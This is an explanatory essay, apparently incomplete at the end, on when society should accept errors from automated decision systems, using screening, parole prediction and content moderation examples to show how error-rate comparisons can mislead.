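# Accepting Occasional Errors in Mass Automated Decisions, and When Error-Rate Comparisons Mislead

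## Error rates, error counts and who the errors fall on

An automated decision system is software that decides individual cases, such as whether a scan shows signs of cancer, whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, or whether a car should brake. Public bodies and companies use these systems because they can handle millions of cases at a low cost per case. The systems make mistakes, as do the people who did the same work before them. A common argument for automation is that if the systems make fewer mistakes than people do, society should accept the mistakes that remain. This argument depends on comparing two error rates, so it helps to know what an error rate counts and leaves out.

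### Decisions and errors

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, describes a decision as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A lettings platform makes a decision when it weighs someone's rental history and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease. A shop's computer that accepts or rejects payment cards using a list the shop drew up does not, because a person has already decided which cards to accept.

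A decision is an error when it differs from the right answer in that case. Take an imaginary screening programme that reads 1,000,000 scans a year, one per person. For each scan, a doctor decides whether to call the patient back for further tests. Suppose that 10,000 of the patients have the disease and that a year's decisions turn out like this:

| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have the disease |
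|---|---|---|
| Doctor calls the patient back | 7,000 (right) | 27,000 (false positives) |
| Doctor does not call the patient back | 3,000 (false negatives) | 963,000 (right) |

A false positive is a case the doctor flagged but should have left alone. A false negative is a case the doctor let through but should have flagged. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that should be flagged, here 10,000 in 1,000,000, or 1%.

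The error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong, and the error count is that rate multiplied by the number of decisions. The doctors make 30,000 errors, which is 3% of all scans. A rate means little unless the reader knows what it is a share of. The same doctors miss 30% of the patients who have the disease, and both figures are correct. The 3% also combines missed cases and false alarms, which have quite different consequences.

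If a machine is to take over, the doctors' 3% becomes the human baseline, the performance with which the machine is compared. A baseline includes a choice of people, cases and reporting rules. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, had to make all of these choices when they compared commercial software with radiologists at a hospital in Seoul. They used the radiologists' original clinical reports rather than asking for new readings of the mammograms. Some findings fell into a middle category that calls for a follow-up scan in six months. They counted these as positive unless at least two such follow-ups had shown no change, and a different rule could have changed the radiologists' score.

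### New errors

Now suppose the screening programme replaces its doctors with a machine that errs in 1% of scans. The number of errors drops from 30,000 to 10,000, but some of those 10,000 may affect patients whose scans the doctors would have read correctly.

Say that 6,000 cases come out wrong under both. The machine then corrects 24,000 of the doctors' errors and makes 4,000 errors of its own, in cases that the doctors would have got right. These 4,000 are new errors. The total has still fallen by 20,000, and the remaining 966,000 patients get the right answer either way, yet 4,000 people are worse off than they would have been under human decision. (Whether the programme wrongs those people is a moral question, and the arithmetic does not settle it.)

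The two error rates determine the net improvement but not the number of new errors. Let *b* be the number of cases that both the doctors and the machine get wrong. The machine corrects 30,000 − *b* errors and creates 10,000 − *b*, so the net improvement is 20,000 whatever the value of *b*. If every machine error falls on a case that the doctors also got wrong, there are no new errors. If the two sets of errors are independent, only about 300 cases will overlap (1% of 30,000), and about 9,700 people will suffer a new error. Two programmes with identical published figures could therefore differ by thousands in the number of people they newly harm. Telling them apart requires running the doctors and the machine on the same cases and counting those that only the machine gets wrong.

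The Seoul study allows such a count for missed cancers, but not for false alarms. Among 454 women whose cancer had appeared in the second breast, the radiologists missed 211 cancers on the mammogram and the software missed 183. Both missed 145. The software found 66 cancers that the radiologists had missed, but missed 38 that they had found. The net gain of 28 detected cancers therefore came with 38 new errors. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, there would have been about 98 new errors, so many of the same images were evidently difficult for both the software and the radiologists.

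Jung and colleagues report that 26 of the 38 women (68%) had earlier had breast-conserving surgery, compared with 27 of the 66 women (41%) whose cancer only the software found. They suggest that radiologists may be better at recognising the distortions that such surgery leaves. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, a much smaller comparison, covered 26 cancers on which the AI and the human readers had disagreed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that the human readers missed. Twenty-six cases are too few to support a general rule about size, but both studies give reason to expect that switching from people to a machine will change which patients bear the errors as well as how many do.

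New errors also arise when one machine replaces another. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, found such errors while updating image-recognition software at Amazon and called them "negative flips". They compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but the two differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would create new errors on 5.2% of the images without changing the error rate. Replacing a doctor with an equally accurate colleague would presumably also create new errors. The existence of new errors is therefore weak evidence against automation in particular, and their number and severity matter more.

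New errors can also occur where a small change in the rule would not be expected to change the answer. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that in extreme cases they include examples far from the borderline, on which the model is highly confident because it has picked up a misleading pattern in its training data. A case that looks easy to a person can therefore go wrong.

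### Irreducible and removable error

No system, human or automated, could eliminate all 10,000 errors. In *Human Judgment and Social Policy* (1996), the psychologist Kenneth Hammond concluded from decades of research on judgment that error is inevitable, and so is injustice for some, because uncertainty can seldom be fully eliminated. MacIver (2020), in *There's no single error rate*, attributes wrong decisions to imperfect information and a finite budget.

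The information available to a rule sets an exact minimum on its errors. Imagine 100 patients whose scans and records look the same, of whom 90 are healthy and 10 are ill. Any fixed rule that uses only the scans and records must give all 100 the same answer. It makes 10 errors if it calls nobody back and 90 if it calls everybody back. The minimum of 10 is irreducible error, which no amount of computing power can lower. Anything above 10 is removable error, which better training data or better design could in principle eliminate.

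Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, state the same division for predictions on a scale, such as a school grade. Write X for the known facts about a person, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction. Then:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

The left-hand side is the average squared error of the predictions. The first term on the right is the irreducible part, which measures how widely outcomes vary among people who look identical on the known facts. The second term, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error, measures how far the prediction for each such group is from that group's true average outcome. A better method can shrink this second term. The equation holds whether a statistical model or a human expert made the predictions.

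They then went looking for the causes of the first term. Hundreds of researchers had competed to predict the school grades of American 15-year-olds from 12,942 survey items collected between birth and age nine. The best entry scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everybody and 1 means perfect prediction. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many for whom the best model had gone badly wrong. (Grades ran from 1.00 to 4.00, and all the names are pseudonyms.)

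- Lola had a neighbour who looked after her before school and grandparents who remodelled their basement so that she and her mother could move in. The survey had not captured this network. The model predicted 3.04 and she reported 3.75.
- Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer on offer, and it put her in the same box as children with far milder troubles, although she and her mother physically fought. The model predicted 2.71 and she reported 1.25.
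- Charles attended school online. In the one term that counted, he worked from the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted 3.15 and he reported 1.75. His grades recovered once his mother found out.

The outcome in Charles's case depended on an event that happened after the survey, so the data could not have included it. Conditions can also change for a whole population at once. A model trained on one hospital's scans may become less accurate when the hospital buys new equipment or begins to see different patients. Retraining restores some of the lost accuracy, but only after enough new cases have come in, and the model will already have made errors in the meantime.

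Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any error rate "irreducible", because the lowest achievable rate always depends on the information available, and better measurement can reduce it. The breast cancer figures support this. Doctors used other means, such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging, to find the 145 cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed on the mammogram. The lowest error rate achievable with one test may therefore be well above the lowest achievable with two. Yan and Rahal add that nobody can know when a system has reached the practical limit of accuracy. An operator can truthfully tell the public that some errors are unavoidable, but will rarely be able to support the much stronger claim that these particular 10,000 are.

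Collecting more data does not fully solve the problem either. As Lundberg and colleagues explain, more cases reduce learning error but do not change irreducible error. More facts about each case reduce irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the number of possible combinations of facts grows faster than the number of cases to learn from. Gathering more facts also draws on the budget in MacIver's account. A second test for a million people may catch more disease, but somebody has to pay for it.

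The split between shared and new errors is a rough guide to which errors can be removed. If a doctor got a case right from the scan alone, the scan probably held enough information, so the 4,000 new errors are a sensible place to start looking for improvements. But the doctor may have made a lucky guess or had information that the software lacked. The software in Seoul, for example, had no access to earlier examinations or clinical information. Design can reduce new errors in some settings. Yan and colleagues retrained an image classifier with an added penalty for departing from its predecessor, and the penalty was heaviest on images that the predecessor had labelled correctly. New errors fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the overall error rate stayed near 30%.

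The 6,000 shared errors are more likely to be irreducible, but they may not be. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) compared jury consultants with two machine-learning models and found a small group of jurors whom the consultants and both models misjudged. The study treats these jurors as inherently ambiguous, but the consultants and models could equally have lacked the same piece of information about them.

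### Three ways of arranging the decision

So far the example has had either a doctor or a machine deciding alone. In practice there is a third arrangement, in which a machine produces an answer that a person reviews before it takes effect. This can be hard to distinguish from a machine deciding alone. Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. On the ICO's strict reading, the reviewer must be trained, consider the relevant facts, have the authority to change the outcome and act before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Neither occasional spot checks nor having designed the system is enough. A manager who examines clocking-in records before issuing a warning for lateness meets the test. A doctor who signs off every result unread would not, and the machine in such a programme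 is deciding alone even if the paperwork suggests otherwise.

When people genuinely review a machine's decisions, the resulting error rate may differ from both the person's and the machine's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined ten datasets in which people made a choice, saw an AI's answer and could then change their minds. The AI was right and the person's first choice wrong in 21% of cases, while the person was right and the AI wrong in 13%. Handing every decision to the AI would therefore have raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points over the people's first choices. But people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it would have corrected them, and they kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. On those averages, review prevented most of the errors the AI would have introduced but also lost most of its corrections, for a net gain of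 roughly 4.5 points. Bringing in a second person to break ties, without showing that person the AI's answer, worked better than giving people the AI's advice.

The argument for tolerating machine mistakes mainly concerns the first two arrangements, human-only and fully automated decisions. Having people review every case uses up much of the labour that automation was meant to save, and the results depend on the reviewers' habits as much as on the machine.

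## The argument for accepting some automated mistakes

Defenders of automated decisions seldom claim that the systems make no mistakes. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, a guide for American public agencies, Coglianese and Lai (2022) accept that AI tools are far from perfect and will introduce errors of their own. They think an administrator should ask whether a particular tool does better than people at a particular task. If it does, its remaining mistakes seem acceptable.

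### The six premises

A lower error rate does not establish that conclusion by itself. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. No available method of deciding is free of error.
2. An error costs about the same whether a person or a machine makes it.
3. The machine errs less often than people do on the same cases.
4. Automation neither changes the number of decisions nor bunches the errors together.
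5. No rare error is costly enough to outweigh the savings.
6. Gains to some people can offset losses to others.

The conclusion is that the organisation should automate and accept the exceptions.

A short calculation shows why the argument needs so many. If an organisation decides N cases, gets a share e of them wrong, and loses c on average with each error, its expected loss from errors is:

L = N × e × c

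If people and machines decide the same number of cases (N) and their errors do equal harm (c), only the error rate (e) can differ, so the method with the lower rate has the lower expected loss. In the imaginary screening programme, the doctors err on 3% of 1,000,000 scans and the machine errs on 1%, so the machine's expected loss is a third of the doctors'.

The assumption about cost can be slightly wrong without changing the result, because the machine's errors would have to cost three times as much on average as the doctors' for the two losses to be equal. The assumption about volume is more fragile, because cheap readings give the programme a reason to scan more people. At 4,000,000 scans a year, the machine would make 40,000 errors, compared with the doctors' 30,000. The extra 3,000,000 people would also get whatever benefit a scan brings, so the higher error count does not by itself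 show that the larger programme is worse. The average cost c must also include very expensive errors, which a trial of ordinary length may not contain.

Arithmetic cannsupport the premise that the 24,000 corrected errors offset the 4,000 new ones, because weighing them against each other treats one patient's gain as compensation for another's loss. Someone who thinks each patient has a claim to the better of the two available readings will not accept the switch based on the total alone.

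The premise that every method makes mistakes is the easiest to accept, but it proves the least. It is enough to rebut the objection that a machine must be perfect before anyone uses it, but does not show that the remaining errors would be expensive to remove or that the organisation has to decide these cases at all.

### Experts against formulas

The claim that the machine errs less often has the longest record of evidence of the six premises. Coglianese and Lai focus on human failings. Tired officials react slowly and forget things, people look for information that confirms what they already believe, and the results of American disability claims differ markedly from one official to the next. They think these failings "almost singlehandedly make the case" for AI in government.

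That conclusion is premature, because a list of human failings doesn't show how often a machine would fail. Some of Coglianese and Lai's examples are also unlike the decisions a mass system makes. The launch of the space shuttle Challenger and the Bay of Pigs invasion were single choices with few precedents, and Coglianese and Lai do not claim that AI would have prevented either disaster. Their water pollution example is more relevant. They say machine learning could help inspectors find up to 600% more violators, but that figure is a projection.

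A direct test puts people and a formula to work on the same cases. The sociologist Ernest Burgess carried one out in the 1920s with the Illinois Parole Board, as Recht recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025). Burgess picked 21 factors, such as whether a prisoner had held a job, gave each man one point for every factor in his favour, and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did. He then compared the score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men:

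| | Correct, as a share of "will keep parole" predictions | Correct, as a share of "will violate parole" predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score (cut-off of ten points) | 86% | 51% |

The score beat the better psychiatrist by one point in the first column and tied in the second. The psychiatrists could also call a man "uncertain", while the score classified every man.

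In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl brought this study together with about a dozen others in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl used "clinical judgment" to mean a conclusion that a trained person reaches informally in their head. A mechanical rule follows written steps that a computer could carry out, and a statistical rule is a mechanical rule based on how often things happened in the past. Meehl gave both sides the same information and limited the answers to a short list, such as "will reoffend" and "will not". (He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.) Under these conditions, he found that the rule was seldom worse than the clinician and often better.

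Psychologists of the time doubted that a formula could apply to an individual. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, this particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of doing so. Allport wrote that if all the causes in his case were known, it would be certain whether he would reoffend. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill later pointed out that this objection would apply to doctors too, because if every patient were unique, past patients would give a doctor no basis for choosing a treatment. Hill's reply is a good one for prediction, since the clinician does not know all the causes either.

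Later reviews counted many more comparisons. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, 1989) covered nearly 100 and reported that the formula equalled or beat the experts in almost all of them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. A 2006 review, which Recht also cites, covered 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better in 52% of them, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were comparable in 38%.

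So the formula often only matched human judgment. The evidence that formulas rarely do worse than people is much stronger than the evidence that they always do better. For an organisation with a million cases to decide, matching people may be enough, because the formula is usually cheaper to run.

The Seoul study and *Beyond AI advice*, both from 2026, suggest that the pattern extends to far more complicated software. The software in Seoul missed fewer cancers than the radiologists, and the AI in the other study was right more often than people's first choices. Neither result repeats Meehl's test. The radiologists in Seoul had information the software lacked, and a count of missed cancers leaves out false alarms.

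Recht argues that the formula's success is close to a mathematical necessity. Let x be the information on file about a person, and let q(x) be the share of people with that information for whom the outcome occurs. Anyone who must predict from the file alone has to give all of them the same prediction, p. If S(p, y) is the score for predicting p when the outcome turns out to be y (1 if it occurs, 0 if it does not), the average score for the group is:

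q(x) × S(p, 1) + (1 − q(x)) × S(p, 0)

The best choice of p depends only on the scoring rule and on q(x), which comes from a count of past cases. When the score is the squared distance between prediction and outcome, the best prediction is q(x) itself. Of the 100 patients with identical scans and records, 10 are ill, so the best forecast for each is a 10% chance of illness. A doctor who tells some of them 5% and others 40% will do worse on average, unless the doctor knows something that is not on file.

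Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure settles which method is best. In practice nobody knows q(x) in advance, so an organisation has to estimate it from past cases, and the estimate goes out of date. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years. A badly maintained formula can therefore do worse than a person. The proof also means that Meehl's evidence cannot show that averages are the right measure of success, because that evidence shows how well formulas do when averages are already the measure.

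### Broken legs

In Meehl's best-known example, a formula gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg, but that fact is missing from the formula's data. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, while the formula will still return 90%. Cases like this seem to show that a person should always be able to overrule the machine.

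Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula often made the results worse, because they treated too many cases as exceptions and made more wrong corrections than right ones.

An invented example shows how that happens. Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and gets 800 right. A reviewer reverses 100 of its answers. In 10 of these cases the reviewer has found a true broken leg, and the formula was wrong every time. In the other 90 the reviewer has only a hunch, and the formula was right at its usual rate of 80%, so it was right in 72. The reversals correct 28 errors (the 10 broken legs and 18 of the hunches) but create 72 new ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 75.6%, even though the reviewer spotted every broken leg.

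The more accurate a yes-or-no formula is, the stronger a reviewer's reasons for overruling it need to be. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overruling the formula helps only when it is wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer picks out. For a formula with a 20% error rate, the reviewer must find cases in which it errs at more than two and a half times its usual rate. For a formula with a 1% error rate, the reviewer must find cases in which it errs at more than fifty times its usual rate.

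A broken leg meets that standard because it is easy to see and practically decides the question, which is true of few facts. Some of the details that families gave Lundberg and colleagues looked decisive in hindsight. But an interviewer who knew in advance that Charles played video games could hardly have predicted a grade as low as his, because many pupils play video games and get good grades.

Meehl proposed treating a reviewer's exceptions like any other prediction. Somebody should record how often a clinician is right when saying that a case is different, and if that record is worse than the formula's, the clinician should defer to the formula. An organisation can also add a common exception to the file so that the formula accounts for it next time, but neither remedy helps the first person with an unusual problem.

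Recht objects that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score does not count, and that the person in front of them cares more about their own case than about the average. Although this does not excuse the reviewer in the invented example, who harmed more people than they helped, it is a reason to check whether the score includes everything that matters before using it to take away the reviewer's discretion.

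### Deciding or leaving the case alone

The studies of experts and formulas assume that somebody has to decide, but an organisation could often leave the case alone. In *To err is algorithm* (Robohub, 2017), Juan Mateos-Garcia of the British innovation foundation Nesta worked out when a machine's decisions are worth having. His example is a video company that matches adverts to millions of videos, too many for staff to match by hand.

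Let a be the machine's accuracy, meaning the share of its decisions that are right. Let r be the reward from a right decision and p the penalty for a wrong one. The expected value of a decision is then:

E = a × r − (1 − a) × p

If leaving the case alone is worth nothing either way, the machine should decide whenever E is above zero, that is, when a × r is greater than (1 − a) × p. Dividing both sides by (1 − a) × r gives:

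a/(1 − a) > p/r

The left-hand side is the odds that the decision is right, and the right-hand side is the ratio of the penalty for a mistake to the reward for a right decision. At 95% accuracy the odds are 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, so deciding is worthwhile as long as the penalty is less than 19 times the reward.

| Share of decisions that are right | The penalty must be less than |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 times the reward |
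| 90% | 9 times the reward |
| 95% | 19 times the reward |
| 99% | 99 times the reward |
| 99.9% | 999 times the reward |

The permitted penalty rises ever more steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% allows the machine to take on decisions in which a mistake does five times as much damage. A poor film recommendation does the viewer almost no harm, so even an inaccurate system is good enough to recommend films. Mateos-Garcia also describes YouTube's decision in 2017 to stop showing adverts on videos with fewer than ten thousand views. Correctly matching an advert to such a video probably earned the company little, but placing one beside an offensive video could cost it a great deal.

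Mateos-Garcia's condition assumes that all mistakes carry the same penalty and that each decision is independent of the others. It also leaves out the cost of running the machine, which an operator would need to subtract from E. p is hard to measure when the harm appears late or falls on somebody outside the organisation. A company that counts only its own losses will use a smaller p than the public would, and will automate decisions that the public would rather it did not automate.

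### Beating a person

Whether a machine should replace a person who already decides is a separate question with a different answer. Let a_m and a_h be the accuracy of the machine and of the human. Let k_m and k_h be what each decision costs to make, and d_m and d_h what the delay costs the people who are waiting. The machine is the better choice when:

a_m × r − (1 − a_m) × p − k_m − d_m > a_h × r − (1 − a_h) × p − k_h − d_h

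Collecting the terms gives:

(a_m − a_h) × (r + p) + (k_h − k_m) + (d_h − d_m) > 0

The first part is the value of the difference in accuracy. Each case that goes from wrong to right gains the reward and avoids the penalty, so it is worth r + p. The other two parts are the savings in money and in time. If those are zero, the more accurate decider is better whatever the ratio of penalty to reward, even though that ratio mattered a lot when the alternative was to do nothing.

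Evidence that a machine outperforms staff therefore does not show that the organisation should be making these decisions at all. Suppose a right decision gains £10 and a wrong one loses £190, and the machine is right in 90% of cases and a person in 85%. Leaving other costs aside, the machine loses an average of £10 a case and the person loses £20. Replacing the person with the machine would save £10 a case, but giving up the task would save £20.

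The machine can also be the better choice when it makes more errors. Suppose the reward and penalty stay the same, but the person is right in 97% of cases and the machine in 96%. The machine's extra errors cost £2 a case on average. If the person's time costs £4 more than the machine's, and the longer wait for a person's decision costs each applicant £1, the machine comes out £3 ahead. This argument depends more heavily on the premise about offsetting than the usual one does, because the £4 goes to the organisation while the extra errors fall on applicants. Unless some of that saving reaches applicants, they get only a shorter wait in return for more mistakes.

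Staff capacity also matters. If staff can handle only n of the N cases that arrive, the comparison is between n human decisions and N automated ones. If both kinds are worth making, with average values of V_h for human decisions and V_m for automated ones, automation produces more total value whenever V_m/V_h is greater than n/N. If staff can reach one case in a hundred, the average automated decision needs to be worth only slightly more than one-hundredth of the average human one.

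### Content moderation, where people cannot decide every case

Content moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules, is the clearest example of a task in which staff can reach only a small share of the cases. In 2015, when Facebook had about 10,000 employees, Fortune (2015) estimated that the company would have to hire millions of people to look at every post, photo and video. That estimate is rough but plausible. Masnick (2019), in *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, cites a figure of 350 million photos a day on Facebook. Checking those photos alone, at ten seconds each, would fill about 120,000 eight-hour shifts every day.

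Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, uses the same figure to show how errors grow with the number of decisions. A moderator who gets 99.9% of decisions right will make one mistake a day if there are 1,000 decisions, 1,000 if there are 1 million, and 350,000 if there are 350 million photos to review. Gillespie's *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* quotes a similar point from Del Harvey, then a vice president at Twitter, who said that a one-in-a-million chance came up 500 times a day there. A journalist who looks for bad decisions on a large platform will therefore always find some, but these examples provide very little information about the error rate.

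Masnick calls his numbers illustrative, and he doubts that "accuracy" has a clear meaning here. At a conference of moderation specialists, he and his colleagues asked the audience to decide eight cases, and the audience did not agree unanimously on any of them. An error rate for moderation has to count departures from somebody's reading of the rules, and reasonable people read the rules differently. That weakens the claim that a machine errs less than people do, because part of the measured difference may be disagreement about the right answer.

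Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in January 2025 that it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what users posted, and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded its action against large spam attacks. On these figures, mistaken removals would have been less than 0.2% of all posts, but even if "millions" meant only 2 million, there would have been 200,000 to 400,000 of them a day. These figures exclude harmful posts that Meta failed to remove.

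Mateos-Garcia's condition can be used to judge such a record, because the alternative to removing a post is leaving it up. If 80% to 90% of removals are right, there are four to nine rightful removals for every wrongful one. Removing posts is then worthwhile only if a wrongful removal does less than four to nine times as much harm as a rightful one prevents. That condition seems easy to satisfy for posts that promote terrorism or sell fake investments. It is doubtful for mild insults, since leaving an insult up does limited damage and losing a legitimate post can matter a good deal to its author.

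Meta changed its practice along these lines, whatever its other motives. In the same announcement, it said it would focus automated detection on illegal content and serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less serious violations, it would wait for a user to report the post before making a decision.

Waiting for complaints also does harm, because somebody has to see a post before they can report it. Mateos-Garcia quotes the scholar Sarah T. Roberts on the people who come across violent videos this way and may be traumatised by them. A system that relies on reports removes fewer legitimate posts by mistake, but it exposes more users to harmful ones.

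In *Governing Online Speech*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021) describes how platforms have moved from treating each post as a question of individual right to relying on two other principles, proportionality and probability. Proportionality means that a rule must take account of other interests in society as well as the interest in a single post. Probability means that, since any system of this size will make mistakes, a platform has to choose which error rates are reasonable and which kind of mistake it would rather make. On this approach, a wrongly deleted post is still an error, but whether the system is bad depends on how often such errors happen and what would have to be given up to prevent them.

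Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, applies the same reasoning to regulation. She argues that correcting errors one at a time is too narrow a way to govern a system like this, and that lawmakers should look at the decisions a platform makes before any individual case arises, such as how sensitive to make a filter and which languages to hire reviewers for. The volume of moderation supports her argument. Techdirt's *The Scale Of Content Moderation Is Unfathomable* cites her comparison of Facebook, which was removing over a million items an hour, with the US Supreme Court, which had decided about 246 free-speech cases in its entire history.

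*Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a published reply to her account, suggests by its title that she has exaggerated the contrast with earlier scholarship, and it remarks that the "standard picture" she calls outdated was only about five years old. There is also a practical reason to keep individual appeals, which are one of the few ways for people outside a company to find out what its filters get wrong. The platforms produce most of the error rates themselves, so a regulator who wants to judge the whole system needs individual errors to check the company's figures against.

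A more basic objection is to the claim that platforms have no alternative to automation. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* notes that companies often present automation as a necessary response to their size, but argues that even if they could automate moderation effectively, it is not clear that they should. The volume of posts depends partly on how a company designs its product. A platform could limit how far a new account's posts travel before anyone reviews them, or how many people can receive a forwarded message. Staff could then check a larger share of the posts that reach a wide audience, and fewer decisions would depend on automation alone.

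## Two kinds of error and the search for rare cases

The machine in the imaginary screening programme errs in 1% of scans and the doctors err in 3%. A machine that never called anybody back would also err in exactly 1%, because it would miss all 10,000 patients who have the disease and be right about the other 990,000. It would be useless for finding the disease, even though its error rate would be a third of the doctors'.

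The comparison is misleading because it treats every error as equally harmful. A missed cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm usually means a few anxious weeks and perhaps a biopsy. The machine's average error is as harmful as the doctors' only if both make the two mistakes in similar proportions. There is no reason to expect that, because an operator can change the machine's proportions by altering one setting.

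### Moving the threshold

Screening software typically gives each scan a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the programme calls the patient back. Imagine that the machine sorts the million patients into four groups according to their chance of having the disease:

| Group | Patients | Chance of disease | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 8,000 | 50% | 4,000 |
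| High risk | 30,000 | 10% | 3,000 |
| Moderate risk | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 |
| Low risk | 862,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |

The programme can choose from five cutoffs. In the last column below, each false positive counts as one unit of harm and each false negative as 20, a ratio chosen only for illustration.

| The programme calls back | False positives | False negatives | Errors, as a share of all scans | Harm |
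|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10,000 | 1% | 200,000 |
| The top group | 4,000 | 6,000 | 1% | 124,000 |
| The top two groups | 31,000 | 3,000 | 3.4% | 91,000 |
| The top three groups | 129,000 | 1,000 | 13% | 149,000 |
| Everybody | 990,000 | 0 | 99% | 990,000 |

Every row uses the same software. An operator who wants to publish a low error rate would pick one of the first two rows, but the third does the least harm.

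The doctors, with 27,000 false positives and 3,000 false negatives, cause 87,000 units of harm. The machine does more harm than they do at every setting, even though its error rate can be a third of theirs. When it misses as many patients as the doctors do, it raises 4,000 more false alarms. Its 1% error rate came from the operator's choice of threshold and had little to do with skill at reading scans. The result could change if missed cancers were given a different weight relative to false alarms. Calling back only the top group does less harm than the doctors do if a missed cancer is less than about 7.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

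The best threshold follows from the two costs. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Calling the patient back is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving the patient alone has an expected loss of p × c_FN. Calling back is the cheaper choice when:

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

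Adding p × c_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives:

p > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN)

If a false negative is 20 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The programme should then call back the patients with a 50% or 10% chance of disease and leave the rest, as the table also shows. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. This threshold also produces the fewest errors, so an engineer who tunes a system to minimise errors has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that both kinds are equally bad.

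Mateos-Garcia's condition for deciding a case or leaving it alone has the same form, but counts the harm prevented by a right decision as a reward. Both rules depend only on the ratio of the harms, so nobody has to put a monetary value on a missed cancer. But operators need probabilities they can trust. If only 3% of the patients rated at 10% risk were ill, calling them back would do more harm than good at a ratio of 20 to 1.

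*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography software with the first radiologist to read each scan, using 115,973 mammograms from five National Health Service screening services and 39 months of follow-up. The software detected more of the cancers, 54.1% compared with the radiologists' 43.7%, but correctly cleared fewer of the women without cancer, 94.3% compared with 95.2%. Because few of the women had cancer, the software's overall error rate works out higher, at about 6.4% compared with 5.7%. It raised roughly five extra false alarms for each extra cancer it found. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than five times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the software, despite its higher error rate.

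The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The incoming scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting. A setting that suits one group of hospitals may therefore give a different mix of errors at another.

### Choosing the cost ratio

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Benjamin Franklin later preferred a hundred instead of ten, which raises the threshold to about 99%.

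A juror who is 95% sure of a defendant's guilt would convict on Blackstone's ratio and acquit on Franklin's. Blackstone and Franklin could agree about all the evidence in the case and still disagree about the verdict, because they disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Better evidence about how often courts err would not settle that disagreement, and in that sense the ratio is a value judgement.

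(Blackstone's ratio sets a price for borderline cases. It doesn't predict that a court will free ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts, since those totals also depend on how strong the evidence usually is.)

Facts can narrow the range of reasonable ratios. Researchers can measure how many false alarms end in a biopsy and how much a year's delay reduces a patient's chance of survival. Somebody must still decide how many needless biopsies are worth one earlier diagnosis, and patients will differ. A woman whose mother died of breast cancer may accept a threshold that produces a hundred false alarms for each earlier diagnosis, while another woman would refuse it. A programme with one threshold applies the same ratio to both women, and if it uses the software's default setting, the manufacturer has in effect chosen that ratio.

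The ratio also depends on what happens to the person the system flags. Sending someone to prison requires far more certainty than looking at a photograph a second time. What happens after a flag matters most when the system is looking for something rare.

### Why most alerts can be false

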